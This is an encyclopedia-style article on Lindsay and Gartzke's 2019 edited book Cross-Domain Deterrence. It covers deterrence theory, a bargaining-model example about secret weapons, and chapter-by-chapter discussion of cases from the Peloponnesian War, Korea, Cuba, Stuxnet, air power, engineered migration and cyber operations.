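# Cross-Domain Deterrence: Strategy in an Era of Complexity, the 2019 book edited by Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke

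## The book's origin and central claim

*Cross-Domain Deterrence: Strategy in an Era of Complexity*, edited by the political scientists Jon R. Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, collects fifteen chapters on using one type of threat to discourage another type of action. A government might threaten sanctions to discourage a cyberattack, or rely on its navy to keep a stronger army from invading. Oxford University Press published the 410-page book on March 14, 2019. Lindsay, who had served in the U.S. Navy, was then at the University of Toronto, and Gartzke ran the Center for Peace and Security Studies at the University of California, San Diego.

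In military usage, a domain is an environment in which forces operate. The Pentagon recognizes five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) use the term more loosely in a later article, *Politics by many other means*. They treat nuclear weapons as a separate domain, although submarines carry them at sea and missiles carry them through space, and they allow for nonmilitary domains such as economic pressure. Their main criterion is whether the difference between two kinds of instrument has political effects.

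The editors wrote the first and last chapters, and the other thirteen fall into four parts. Part one is about the concept itself, with chapters on American foreign policy, deterrence theory and nuclear strategy. Part two covers military domains: cyberspace, antisatellite weapons, air power against ground forces, and sea power against land power. Part three, on communication and credibility, covers international law, secret military capabilities in the late Cold War and the protection of allies. Part four considers military means alongside nonmilitary ones, including migration that one government deliberately provokes to put pressure on another.

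### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm from acting exceed the gain. Compellence uses threats to make an opponent do something, or stop something already begun. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) illustrates the difference with a gunman. If he warns a stranger not to come closer, he is deterring. If he demands the stranger's wallet, he is compelling, and if he orders the stranger to stay back and toss the wallet over, he is doing both. Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence.

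Governments also blur the distinction, partly because they tend to describe their own conduct as defensive. China has built up missiles, patrol craft and fighters that could keep American forces away from its coast. Beijing may see these as a way to deter American intervention over Taiwan, while Washington may see them as an attempt to make it accept a change in the status quo.

In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States drew on several kinds of force both to compel and to deter the Soviet Union. *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince, 2015) records a discussion of the case at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States used a naval blockade, the threat of an air campaign and changes in its nuclear posture to compel the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba. Its naval superiority in the area and its nuclear arsenal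 deterred Moscow from escalating the conflict, either by intensifying it or by extending it to new means or places.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm afterward. NATO relied on punishment early in the Cold War, when it countered the Soviet Union's stronger conventional forces with the threat of nuclear retaliation. By the end of the Cold War, NATO's conventional forces had improved enough to provide a good deal of denial as well.

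Under either method the threat has to be credible, meaning that the target must believe the other side would carry it out. Credibility is hard to establish because threatening is much easier than fighting. A bluffer and a determined defender can issue the same warning, so the target can't distinguish them by words alone. Game theorists call such warnings cheap talk. A signal is informative when it takes enough resources, or commits the sender firmly enough, that a bluffer would not send it.

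### How the term arose

The practice of cross-domain deterrence is much older than the term. Sparta relied on its army to deter Athens, while Athens relied on its navy to deter Sparta. Lindsay and Gartzke draw a comparison with the history of deterrence in general. States had always threatened one another, but strategists began to theorize about deterrence in earnest only after 1945, when the damage from a nuclear war came to exceed any conceivable benefit of winning it. Nuclear weapons alone caused that rethinking, whereas a range of inventions, especially in space and computing, led strategists to rethink cross-domain deterrence.

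In 2007 China tested a missile against a satellite and left a large cloud of debris in low Earth orbit. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood computers with traffic until they stop responding, struck Estonia the same year and Georgia in 2008. Lindsay and Gartzke attribute both campaigns to Russia. In their view, the attacks showed that governments or "patriotic hackers" could use the internet to harm a civilian economy or support an invasion.

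American planners had reason to consider space and cyberspace together. U.S. forces depend on satellites for intelligence, communications, navigation and early warning of missile launches, and the satellites depend on electronic data links, so an attack in orbit or on a network could hamper ships and aircraft thousands of miles away. Retaliation in kind was also unattractive, at least in space. Debris from a destroyed satellite endangers everything in the same orbit, including the attacker's own satellites, and the country with the most satellites has the most to lose. The White House's 2011 strategy for cyberspace therefore reserved the right to respond by diplomatic, informational, military or economic means.

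Accounts differ slightly on when the term "cross-domain deterrence" first appeared. The publisher's description of *Cross-Domain Deterrence* dates it to the end of the George W. Bush administration. In a 2016 paper, Lindsay and Gartzke write that it "appears" to have emerged around the start of Barack Obama's, inside U.S. Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The two dates may be only months apart, since Obama succeeded Bush in January 2009. By July 2010 the term was in the title of a think-tank paper, *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*, in which James Lewis warned that some opponents may misread a deterrent threat and others may not feel threatened at all.

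The Obama administration also created a Pentagon office that put nuclear forces, missile defense, space and cyberspace under one assistant secretary. In 2010 this office convened the Cross-Domain Deterrence Initiative, a working group that brought senior academics and industry experts to the Pentagon for classified briefings. According to Lindsay and Gartzke, the participants worried most about uncertainty. There was no observable history of how states use the new weapons, and there were no shared norms about what counts as a proportionate reply, so a move that one side meant as calming might provoke the other to strike first. The participants also raised more practical questions, including how a government can deter an attack when it can't tell who sent it, and whether anyone would believe a threat of military retaliation for hacking that turns out to be only a nuisance.

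Gartzke and Lindsay took these questions into a research program based at UC San Diego. The notes of the university's *Cross-Domain Deterrence Workshop* (2014), which the Office of Naval Research helped fund, show that the scholars there disagreed about what was new. One view was that cross-domain deterrence is no different from classical deterrence and already existed in the nineteenth century, as new technologies entered warfare. Another was that the novelty lies in uncertainty about punishment. In a mature deterrent relationship, the challenger knows roughly which act will bring which punishment, but with a new kind of act neither side knows. The Center for Global Security Research's *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Report*, from Livermore's next seminar, describes an authoritative definition as still "elusive" in 2015. The program lasted about a decade and led to a second book,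 Gartzke and Lindsay's *Elements of Deterrence* (2024).

The editors mostly agree with skeptics who doubt that cross-domain deterrence is new, and the history supports them. In the book's chapter on American foreign policy, Michael Nacht, Patricia Schuster and Eva Uribe examine the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program. They find that the United States generally stayed at first in the domain where a crisis began, and when it later moved into others, it tried to avoid provoking retaliation. If presidents were already making such choices in 1950, the concept's value depends on whether it helps explain them.

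### Winning and warning

Lindsay and Gartzke's explanation starts from the claim that how a state deters affects the deterrence it gets. They describe deterrence as having several goals, which they summarize as "the attempt to get your way, without a fight, at low cost." A tool that helps with one of these goals may hurt another. If deterrence had a single goal, the claim would be trivial, because a state could simply pick the tool that served it best.

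The book calls two of the goals winning and warning. Winning means prevailing if there is a fight, and it requires military power. Warning means making interests and strength clear enough to avoid a fight, so that both sides can see which bargains are acceptable and where the red lines are. Different military forces serve both goals to different degrees.

Mobility is the editors' main example. Aircraft are very good at destroying an army that is moving in the open, because they arrive fast and hit hard. But they can also leave fast, so an opponent may doubt that they will still be there when the shooting starts. Similarly, a fleet can project force across an ocean but can also sail away from a crisis. Ground troops are slow, hard to hide and expensive to keep in the field. They may suffer badly in an attack and cannot easily get out of its way, which makes their presence a more believable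 sign that their government will fight.

The United States used this property in Europe during the Cold War and still does in Korea. Its troops in Europe served as a tripwire, because a Soviet attack would kill Americans and make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. They could serve this purpose without being able to defeat an invasion. Their presence helped reassure allies who doubted that an American president would risk Washington to save Paris or Bonn.

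The editors treat these properties as changeable. A state that builds bases and stocks supplies near a likely front makes its aircraft a more convincing threat. A warship with hundreds of sailors aboard can also signal commitment if its government somehow binds itself to keeping the ship in danger. Special forces signal little, even though they fight on land, because they depend on secrecy. The argument therefore depends largely on mobility and visibility, and a force's domain is a rough guide to both.

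In their 2020 article, Lindsay and Gartzke extended the comparison to six kinds of force. The article's terms "credibility" and "effectiveness" correspond roughly to warning and winning, and "efficiency" means keeping the costs and risks of military operations low.

| Kind of force | Credibility | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Advantage | Depends on context | Disadvantage |
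| Sea | Depends on context | Advantage | Depends on context |
| Air | Disadvantage | Advantage | Depends on context |
| Nuclear missiles | Advantage | Depends on context | Disadvantage |
| Space | Depends on context | Advantage | Advantage |
| Cyber | Disadvantage | Depends on context | Advantage |

The authors' point is that no row has an advantage in all three columns. The entries are admittedly broad judgments drawn from the literature on each domain, and seven of the eighteen depend on context. The table is more useful as a list of hypotheses than as a ranking.

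States can often combine forces so that one covers the weakness of another, but sometimes they have to choose between fighting effectively and signaling resolve. NATO massed its troops far forward in West Germany, which reassured allies and showed resolve, though a defense in depth, with forces spread back across Western Europe, would probably have fought better.

### Why a secret can cause a war

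Secrecy produces a sharper conflict between the two goals. The editors explain this with the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in international relations. In this model, war destroys lives and resources, so some settlement always exists that would leave both sides better off than fighting. War therefore needs a further cause, such as uncertainty about relative strength or resolve, or a commitment problem, in which a side cannot trust the other to keep to a deal. Uncertainty matters most here because each side has a motive to maintain it. States bluff to get better terms, and they hide capabilities to fight better.

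In an illustrative example that is not from the book, A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A war would give the whole prize to the winner and cost each side 10. B thinks that A would win with probability 0.6. B therefore expects a war to leave it with 30, which is 40 minus 10 in costs, so it will concede at most 70 to avoid one.

But A has a secret weapon, and its true chance of winning is 0.85. It expects 85 − 10 = 75 from a war and will not settle for less. B's best offer is 70, so they fight.

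B can really expect only 15 − 10 = 5 from war, so it would gain from any deal that leaves it more than 5. Any division giving A between 75 and 95 would leave both sides better off than fighting. B rejects these deals only because it doesn't know about the weapon.

A can't convince B just by announcing that it has the weapon, because an A without one would gain from making the same claim. To be believed, A has to show how the weapon works. If B can then neutralize it, A's odds of winning return to 0.6, and A can get only 50 to 70 from a bargain. A expects 75 from keeping the weapon secret and fighting, so it does that, and war happens even though neither side has miscalculated.

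The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs, here 20, so a war follows only if A rates its own chances more than 0.2 above B's estimate of them. A weaker secret weapon that raised A's chance to 0.75 would not cause a war, because A would accept 65 and B would already concede up to 70. There would also be no war if B had no countermeasure, because A would willingly reveal the weapon and bargain for something between 75 and 95.

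Nuclear missiles are good for warning because an opponent who knows all about them still has great difficulty stopping them. Clandestine capabilities, which lose much or all of their value once the opponent knows how they work, are good for winning but bad for warning. Many cyber operations are clandestine in this sense, because the victim can patch the flaw they exploit. Lindsay and Gartzke consider the combination of cyber operations with nuclear weapons the clearest clash between winning and warning.

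The model simplifies by treating each state as a single calculating actor. The editors concede in their 2020 article that it does little to explain which goal a government will put first. That depends on leaders' personalities, bureaucracies and elections. The model can show how a choice of weapon reduces clarity, but it can't predict whether a government will care about that.

### Why success in one domain moves the contest to another

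A state that deters well in one domain gives its opponents a reason to try another. Lindsay and Gartzke say that challengers "design around" the barrier, a phrase they borrow from Alexander George and Richard Smoke's older study of American deterrence. Britain's navy long deterred stronger continental armies from invading. In 1940 Germany tried to get around the navy by defeating the Royal Air Force, which would have exposed the fleet, and gave up its invasion plans when that failed. It later used submarines, with some success until the Allies developed a workable system of intelligence and antisubmarine warfare.

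The editors draw the surprisingly optimistic conclusion from this pattern that frequent gray-zone activity is partly a sign that deterrence works against the most serious dangers. Analysts use "gray zone" to mean hostile acts below the level that would bring military retaliation, such as hacking, harassment by merchant vessels or the building of artificial islands. If large wars between major powers have become too destructive to be worthwhile, rivals will look for smaller gains in areas where nobody has made a credible threat.

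That may be right, but the argument is hard to test, because a provocation can count as evidence that deterrence failed or that it succeeded. The scholars at UC San Diego's 2014 workshop faced this problem when they discussed Russia's actions in Ukraine that year. Some thought American deterrence had failed. Others replied that the United States had never tried to deter those actions and lacked the means to do it. American pressure may also have kept Russia from going further, though Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 suggests that any such effect was temporary. Choosing between these readings requires knowing beforehand what the defender was trying to prevent.

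The editors do not claim that moving between domains is safe. A new technology can create moves that no declared policy covers, and leaders who have to improvise a reply may miscalculate. Participants in the workshop hypothesized that complexity might make escalation more likely by leaving more to chance, or less likely because leaders fear leaving more to chance. They did not choose between the two hypotheses.

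### Classical deterrence as a special case

Lindsay and Gartzke's most ambitious claim, made in the 2016 paper, is that deterrence within one domain is a special case of a more general phenomenon. Cold War theorists mostly asked how nuclear weapons could prevent nuclear war. Because the threat and the act it was meant to prevent were of the same type, the choice of means hardly came up. The concluding chapter of *Cross-Domain Deterrence* states the claim slightly more cautiously, saying that the existing theory "may actually be a subset" of the cross-domain one, which gives the choice of means the same weight as the choice of ends.

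A theory of deterrence in which the means can vary logically includes one in which they stay fixed. The broader theory is useful only if changing the means changes the result. The bargaining example shows only that it could, and evidence of whether it does in practice has to come from the historical cases. Patrick Morgan, who wrote the chapter on the past and future of deterrence theory, would prefer a narrower concept. He thinks people already apply deterrence, including cross-domain deterrence, to far more than it can reasonably cover.

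## Armies, navies, air power and non-military pressure

If the choice of means affects deterrence, the effect should be easiest to see when two rivals are strong in different domains, as Athens and Sparta were. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, wrote the book's chapter on the Peloponnesian War, which the two cities fought from 431 to 404 BC.

### Athens and Sparta

Athens had the best navy in Greece, a system of tributary allies, and long walls that joined the city to its port at Piraeus. Sparta had the best infantry, but its leaders disliked sending it far from home, because the Helots, Sparta's state-owned serfs, might revolt while it was away.

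The Athenian leader Pericles thought the navy was the better asset. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, find four reasons in the speech that Thucydides attributes to him in his history of the Peloponnesian War. Athens could live off trade and its overseas territory during a long war, whereas Sparta had to finish quickly to protect its farms. Spartan victories on land could not stop Athenian raids from the sea. Seamanship took so much practice that Sparta would struggle to build a rival fleet. And while Athens controlled the sea, it could avoid battle with a larger army.

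For a time in the mid-fifth century BC, this asymmetry helped keep the peace because each side expected to lose in the other's domain. According to the editors' summary of Rovner's chapter, shifting alliances then made the balance of power hard to judge. *Thucydides and the Long War Problem* (Rovner 2017), an article on the same war, puts more weight on wishful thinking. Each side imagined winning without having to fight the enemy where it was strong. Athens hoped that small raids on the coast would set off a Helot revolt, while Sparta hoped that Persia would join the war and bring its navy.

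Once the war began, the same asymmetry discouraged decisive battles. Sparta broke off promising amphibious operations in 429 and 428 BC. It also abandoned its allies in the civil war on Corcyra, now Corfu, when it had a chance to detach the island from Athens. Athenian commanders on land avoided battle in 425 and 424 BC after learning that Spartan troops were coming. In 418 BC Argos fought Sparta in the largest battle of the war. Athens sent only a small force to help Argos, although a heavy defeat so close to home might have ruined Sparta.

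The Peloponnesian War lasted 27 years. Sparta had a refuge on land and Athens had one at sea, so neither had to surrender, and neither wanted to because both believed their survival was at stake.

This is good evidence that the choice of means matters, though it does little to recommend cross-domain deterrence. Fear made each side reluctant to start a war, but also reluctant to do what was needed to win one. The bargaining model helps explain why that prolonged the fighting. The two sides normally learn how strong the other is by fighting battles, which brings their expectations close enough for a deal, but they learn very little when commanders avoid battle.

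Nash (2018), in *Sea Power in the Peloponnesian War*, objects that the usual contrast between Sparta as a land power and Athens as a sea power makes naval strategy seem relevant only to Athens. Many scholars accept that Sparta won only after it took up sea power itself. Persian money eventually paid for the Spartan fleet that destroyed the Athenian navy at Aegospotami in 405 BC. The stalemate therefore ended once Sparta was no longer only a land power, which fits Rovner's explanation of why it had lasted so long. But the contrast between land power and sea power describes the war's early years better than its last ones.

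Because one ancient war can't show how navies affect deterrence in general, Gartzke and Lindsay compared countries with different kinds of armed forces. After accounting for total military spending, they found that countries with disproportionately large navies receive more diplomatic recognition, use force farther from home and get into more militarized disputes. They argue that these disputes happen because leaders with large navies are tempted to intervene in places they care less about, and because other countries can't be sure a mobile force will stay. But the correlation could also arise because countries with distant interests have more reason to build navies and more to quarrel about.

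### Korea, Cuba and Stuxnet

Unlike Athens and Sparta, which had little choice of means, the United States has had almost every kind of force at its disposal since 1945, so its crises show what a government does when it can choose. *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, by Nacht, Schuster and Uribe, examines three such crises and finds that Washington generally responded first in the domain where the crisis began and widened its response cautiously.

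The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South with ground forces. President Harry Truman committed American aircraft and ships within two days and ground troops three days later. When Chinese armies entered the war that autumn, the United States kept its bombing campaign inside Korea. After the conventional fighting reached a stalemate, the United States made a veiled nuclear threat to help secure the 1953 armistice, though historians disagree about how much the threat mattered.

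Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba under pressure from the blockade and the threats behind it. In return, Washington publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and journalists later traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation, which neither government has officially acknowledged. Lindsay and Gartzke describe it as an American attempt to disrupt the nuclear program without starting a war. Iran did not go to war over it and continued enriching uranium.

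Whether these crises fit the first half of the finding depends on how domains are defined. In Korea, American aircraft and ships were in action before American infantry, so the United States stayed in the original domain only if all conventional forces count as one domain. A blockade also differs from a nuclear missile, and computer code from a centrifuge. Chris Demchak, who reviewed the book, thought some of its cases fit the concept poorly.

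Stuxnet is also an odd example of deterrence. The target of a deterrent threat has to know about it, while Stuxnet worked only as long as Iran was unaware of it. It was sabotage that set back the nuclear program without requiring Iran's leaders to decide anything.

The second half of the finding, about caution, holds up better. Even so, a government that is careful about its means can still provoke a wider war by expanding its aims. The most dangerous escalation in Korea came from a change of aim rather than a new type of weapon. In October 1950, American and allied troops crossed into North Korea, and their goal changed from defending the South to reunifying the country. China then intervened.

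### Aircraft over the battlefield

In his chapter, Phil Haun, a former commander of an A-10 attack aircraft squadron, applies deterrence to what armies do during wars. Most writing on deterrence is about preventing wars, a focus he traces to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. That game suits a single nuclear crisis, but in a war the same opponents face each other repeatedly, and one side can deter a particular maneuver even while attacking the other's country.

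Haun argues that control of the air deters ground forces from massing and maneuvering. *Tactical Air Power Theory*, a chapter in his later book on the Vietnam War, explains the mechanism. An army needs to concentrate its troops and move them to the decisive point. Both make it easy to see from above, since a large mechanized unit has few places to hide and a moving vehicle stands out against a still background. Troops who fear air attack therefore scatter and take cover. If a hostile army is also nearby, they face a dilemma, because scattered troops can't stop a ground attack and concentrated troops are good targets for aircraft.

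The chapter in *Cross-Domain Deterrence* gives five conditions on which this effect depends:

- the degree of air superiority over the battlefield
- the air force's ability to find and target ground forces
- the makeup of the enemy's forces
- the presence of friendly ground forces
- a permissive environment

The later work helps explain several of them. Pilots flying fast and high can miss a tank among trees or a well-camouflaged guerrilla, so air power deters a mechanized army better than an insurgency. Bad weather and darkness give troops a chance to move. Friendly ground forces matter because without them the enemy loses little by hiding.

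Haun's example is Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. The Iraqi government expected only an air campaign and dispersed its army to survive it. Dispersal may have reduced the damage from air strikes, but it left the army exposed when American ground forces invaded. The threat of air attack had changed Iraqi behavior before most of the bombs fell. Iraq's mistaken expectation also contributed to the dispersal, since a government that expected an invasion might have accepted more losses from the air to keep its army together.

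North Vietnam twice took that risk. In 1968 it massed troops around the American base at Khe Sanh, and U.S. aircraft supporting the ground defense destroyed two North Vietnamese divisions. In the Easter Offensive of 1972 it sent fourteen divisions into South Vietnam, with a similar result. According to Haun, its leaders sacrificed their armies for larger political goals. Deterrence failed both times, although the threat was real and air power could carry it out.

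Haun also compares American air campaigns by method. Those that attacked enemy forces in the field achieved their military objectives in eight of eleven cases and their political ones in five. Campaigns against supply lines and troop movements achieved their military objectives in one of six cases and never achieved their political ones. Attacking armies worked better than attacking their supplies in these campaigns, but the figures don't separate deterrence from the other effects of the attacks. Haun thinks air power's largest effect is on operations that never take place, which nobody can count directly. The best evidence would be orders or testimony showing that a commander wanted to concentrate his troops but decided against it because of aircraft.

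His argument adds to the editors' claim that aircraft are poor at warning because they can leave before the shooting starts. During a war, the shooting has already started and the aircraft are overhead, so an enemy commander has much less reason to doubt the threat. Aircraft can therefore be effective at deterring an army's next move even if they are weak at preventing a war.

### Migration as a weapon

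Armies and air forces are of little use against a crowd of unarmed civilians at a border. Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist at Tufts University and MIT, studies what she calls coercive engineered migration, in which a government or other group creates or manipulates a flow of people, or threatens to, in order to win concessions. Her chapter challenges the common belief, which goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, that compellence is harder than deterrence. She finds that weak actors have often used migration to compel much stronger states to change their policies.

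Morocco put this kind of pressure on Spain in spring 2021, when its officials let more than 8,000 people cross into the Spanish enclave of Ceuta in two days. Greenhill told E-International Relations (2023) that Morocco wanted to punish Spain and change Spanish policy toward the Polisario Front, a movement seeking independence for Western Sahara. In March 2022 Spain endorsed Morocco's plan for the territory, though the border crisis was one of several pressures on Spain.

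Such threats work in two ways, for which Tufts Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026) gives Greenhill's terms. "Swamping" overwhelms a country's capacity to absorb migrants, while "agitating" exploits its internal divisions to reduce its willingness to absorb them. Liberal democracies are especially vulnerable to agitation because they have usually made legal and moral commitments to protect people fleeing persecution, and some of their citizens are usually unwilling to accept the burden. A government angers those citizens if it admits the migrants, but if it turns them away, it publicly breaks its commitments and critics at home and abroad can accuse it of hypocrisy. Giving the coercing state what it wants may look like the easiest way out. A dictatorship that has made no such commitments risks less by closing the border.

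In the first edition of her book *Weapons of Mass Migration*, Greenhill identified at least 56 attempts to coerce through migration between 1951 and 2006, or about one a year. The coercers achieved virtually all their goals in 57 percent of the cases and at least some of them in nearly 75 percent. Banulescu-Bogdan's congressional testimony, *Weaponized Mass Migration* (2026), cites Greenhill's research for a count of more than 85 cases since 1951, in which almost three-quarters of the coercers achieved some of their goals.

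These rates are high for coercion of any kind, but a typical government might not have the same success. Greenhill suggests that states may use the method only against targets they already consider highly vulnerable. "At least some" is also an easy standard to meet when a coercer makes many demands, so the 57 percent figure is more informative.

The method is also limited because migrants make their own decisions, and they may come in larger numbers or go in different directions than the coercer planned. The target can also remove the threat by accepting everyone. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union gave Ukrainians immediate legal status, and more than four million now have temporary protection. Banulescu-Bogdan argues that granting this status kept Russia from exploiting their flight. Greenhill adds that such a policy is much easier when the public does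 not see the newcomers as threatening, and that their identity matters far more than their number.

Many governments have instead paid neighboring countries to hold migrants back. In *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration*, an interview with Nahabedian (2025), Greenhill warned that these neighbors can then demand more money by threatening to stop enforcement or release the people they have detained.

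Most of these cases are compellence, but migration can also deter. Greenhill believes that Nicaragua, which helped migrants travel toward the United States, mainly wanted the Biden administration to leave it alone and not press it to democratize. A threat to send migrants in order to discourage diplomatic pressure is cross-domain deterrence in the strict sense, and neither side uses military force.

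Of the six chapters, Greenhill's offers the strongest support for the editors' claim. The coercers in her cases were mostly too weak to get their way with armies or money, but they often won concessions by using migration instead. Its power depends heavily on the target country's laws and politics, which a ranking of instruments by mobility or visibility would leave out.

### Reassurance, trade and sanctions

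Joshua Shifrinson's chapter, which focuses on ends rather than means, uses newly available archival records to study American efforts to deter the Soviet Union from repression in Poland and East Germany at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had troops in both countries, while the United States relied on diplomacy, combining reassurance with threats to isolate Moscow. Shifrinson treats this as linkage politics, in which a government ties separate issues together so that the other side's bad behavior on one issue hurts it on another. By the end of 1989, Poland had a non-Communist prime minister, East Germany had opened the Berlin Wall, and Soviet troops had not intervened.

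He concludes that differences in political goals can matter as much as differences in means. Washington was pressing a new interest in Eastern Europe, which had been secondary to its traditional military concerns. He also thinks linking issues can let rivals delay while they work out what they want, which may help them avoid an early confrontation.

The case usefully broadens the concept, but it is weak evidence that American threats worked. Mikhail Gorbachev might have kept his troops in their barracks without them. He had told the United Nations in December 1988 that every country should be free to choose its own system, and he had strong economic reasons to avoid a break with the West. Reassurance may also have influenced him more than the threats did, by making it less dangerous for him to let the two governments fall.

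Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang find that East Asian military spending fell significantly "by many measures" over about 25 years. Most observers would expect it to have risen, because China has been building forces to keep the American military at a distance and the United States has moved forces toward Asia. Huang and Kang argue that security is only one of several domains in which East Asian countries deal with one another, alongside trade and social ties. A government that looks only at the military domain may misjudge the danger and start a spiral of hostility that it meant to prevent.

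The result depends largely on the measure. Military spending can fall as a share of the economy while the budget grows. If an economy doubles and the military's share drops from 3 percent to 2 percent, the military gets a third more money. The share is a reasonable measure of how much a government is willing to sacrifice for defense, but a neighbor worried about missiles and ships will care more about the total. A low share may also reflect American protection, which lets allies spend less even if they would not feel safe without it. The trend they describe had ended in at least one important country by December 2022, when Japan decided to raise defense and related spending to 2 percent of GDP by 2027, after decades at around 1 percent.

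Huang and Kang's evidence supports a warning against neglecting nonmilitary relations more than it supports the claim that different means produce different kinds of deterrence. They don't show that trade deterred anyone from a particular act.

The book gives economic pressure little separate treatment. cPASS, the UC San Diego center behind the project, names both economic sanctions and population flows as nonmilitary means of coercion, but only population flows have their own chapter. Economic means appear within other arguments. Shifrinson mentions financial measures that could make the use of force less attractive, Huang and Kang discuss economic ties, and the editors note in their conclusion that states have often combined force with diplomacy and economic statecraft. The conclusion's list of the instruments examined in the book ranges from nuclear weapons to engineered migration but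 omits sanctions.

The omission matters because sanctions are among the most common responses to acts that do not justify a war, and they can provoke retaliation in another domain. After the European Union imposed sanctions on Belarus, its government began flying in people from Iraq, Syria and other countries in 2021 and directing them to the Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian borders. The EU pressed Middle Eastern governments to stop cheap flights to Minsk, and Poland built a steel barrier that cost about $415 million.

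## Cyber, space and secret capabilities

Opponents can usually assess armies, fleets and crowds at a border, which are hard to hide, but not clandestine capabilities, which include many cyber weapons and some space ones. The United States has allegedly used cyber and electronic techniques to disable North Korean missiles before launch. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that North Korea could fix the weaknesses these techniques exploit if it knew what they were.

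Like Stuxnet, these techniques can't deter an opponent who is unaware of them. Green and Long took their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union secretly builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if America attacks. The Soviet leaders could have announced the machine without weakening it, but a government that depends on a hidden flaw in an enemy's software would weaken its capability by revealing it.

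### Deterring cyberattacks and deterring with them

In her chapter, Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist then at the Naval War College, distinguishes deterring attacks in cyberspace from using cyberspace to support deterrence elsewhere. Secrecy is mainly a problem for the second. A government that wants to prevent a cyberattack can threaten sanctions or air strikes, which everyone knows it can carry out, though it still has to find out who attacked. A government that wants to deter an invasion by threatening to hack the invader has to convince the invader that it can get into its networks.

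In *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a 2018 talk, Schneider reviewed the evidence on escalation and signaling. War games, surveys of Americans and two statistical studies of unclassified data had found no sign that states escalate in response to cyber operations. War games had also produced no evidence that cyber operations work as signals. It is hard to connect an operation to its effect, and a threat to hack someone is easy to make and not binding.

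These findings may have the same explanation. A target that doesn't notice an operation, or can't interpret it, has little reason to hit back or back down. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out an important limit to the finding on escalation, which is that researchers had no case of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

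A later war game tested both kinds of cyber deterrence. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe Tantalus, a game that 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Each player chose an action, received any threats from the other players and could then change the choice. This let the researchers see when a threat stopped a planned attack, which is almost impossible to observe in real life.

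Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. But threats of cyber punishment changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. Nuclear threats are a demanding comparison, but the result fits Schneider's view that cyber operations are a poor way to deter acts in other domains. Players made far fewer threats to deter cyberattacks than to deter conventional attacks, apparently because they thought cyberattacks were inevitable. Real governments have more to lose than players in a game, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of how often deterrence would succeed.

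### Would Americans retaliate for a cyberattack?

Schneider's talk also presented a survey experiment, separate from the book, in which respondents read about an attack on an American power plant. Its nine scenarios combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Comparing different weapons that caused the same damage could show whether people respond to the harm itself or to how the attacker caused it.

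Schneider and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, described what appears to be the same survey in an article for Good Authority, and published their research in 2019. They recruited almost 1,100 U.S. citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent supported responding with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear.

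If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, and each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The 20-point gap between cyber and nuclear attacks is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks could be. Mechanical Turk respondents are also not a random sample of Americans.

Kreps and Schneider offer several possible reasons for the difference. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. They may also find it less frightening, because there are no bombs, the attacker is harder to identify, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. The cause was still unclear when *Responding to Uncertainty* took up the question. Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), a later experiment, found that Americans supported retaliation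 in kind but became more willing to escalate as casualties and economic damage rose.

Kreps and Schneider wrote amid rumors that the first Trump administration would threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack on infrastructure. They argued that Americans would consider this excessive, and that the lack of public support would make the threat hard to believe. Their survey is less decisive on that point, since opinions about an imaginary attack might change quickly after a real one. It does support the editors' claim that the means of attack matter, because responses differed by means even when the number of deaths was the same.

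### The paradox of capability and vulnerability

A military that depends on computers can become both stronger and easier to disable, which Schneider calls a paradox of capability and vulnerability in her chapter. Her report *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider 2016) grew out of a conference organized by the book's editors and Michael Nacht. It illustrates the paradox with the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet-designed antiaircraft missile. The missile's advertised chance of destroying its target was 50 percent with the old analog radar and 72 to 99 percent with a digital one. But enemies can attack the digital radar's software and network connections, and its operators may lose the skill to notice false data and override it. In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace without any response from Syria's fairly competent air defenses, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut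 the defenses down.

Schneider argues that this dependence on networks gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side wants to disable the stronger side's networks early because it will lose otherwise. The stronger side can't fight well without those networks, so it wants to destroy the weapons that threaten them. Military superiority, which normally helps deter war, can therefore make both sides more eager to start one. Schneider compares this with Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, when an American embargo threatened to immobilize its navy and contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

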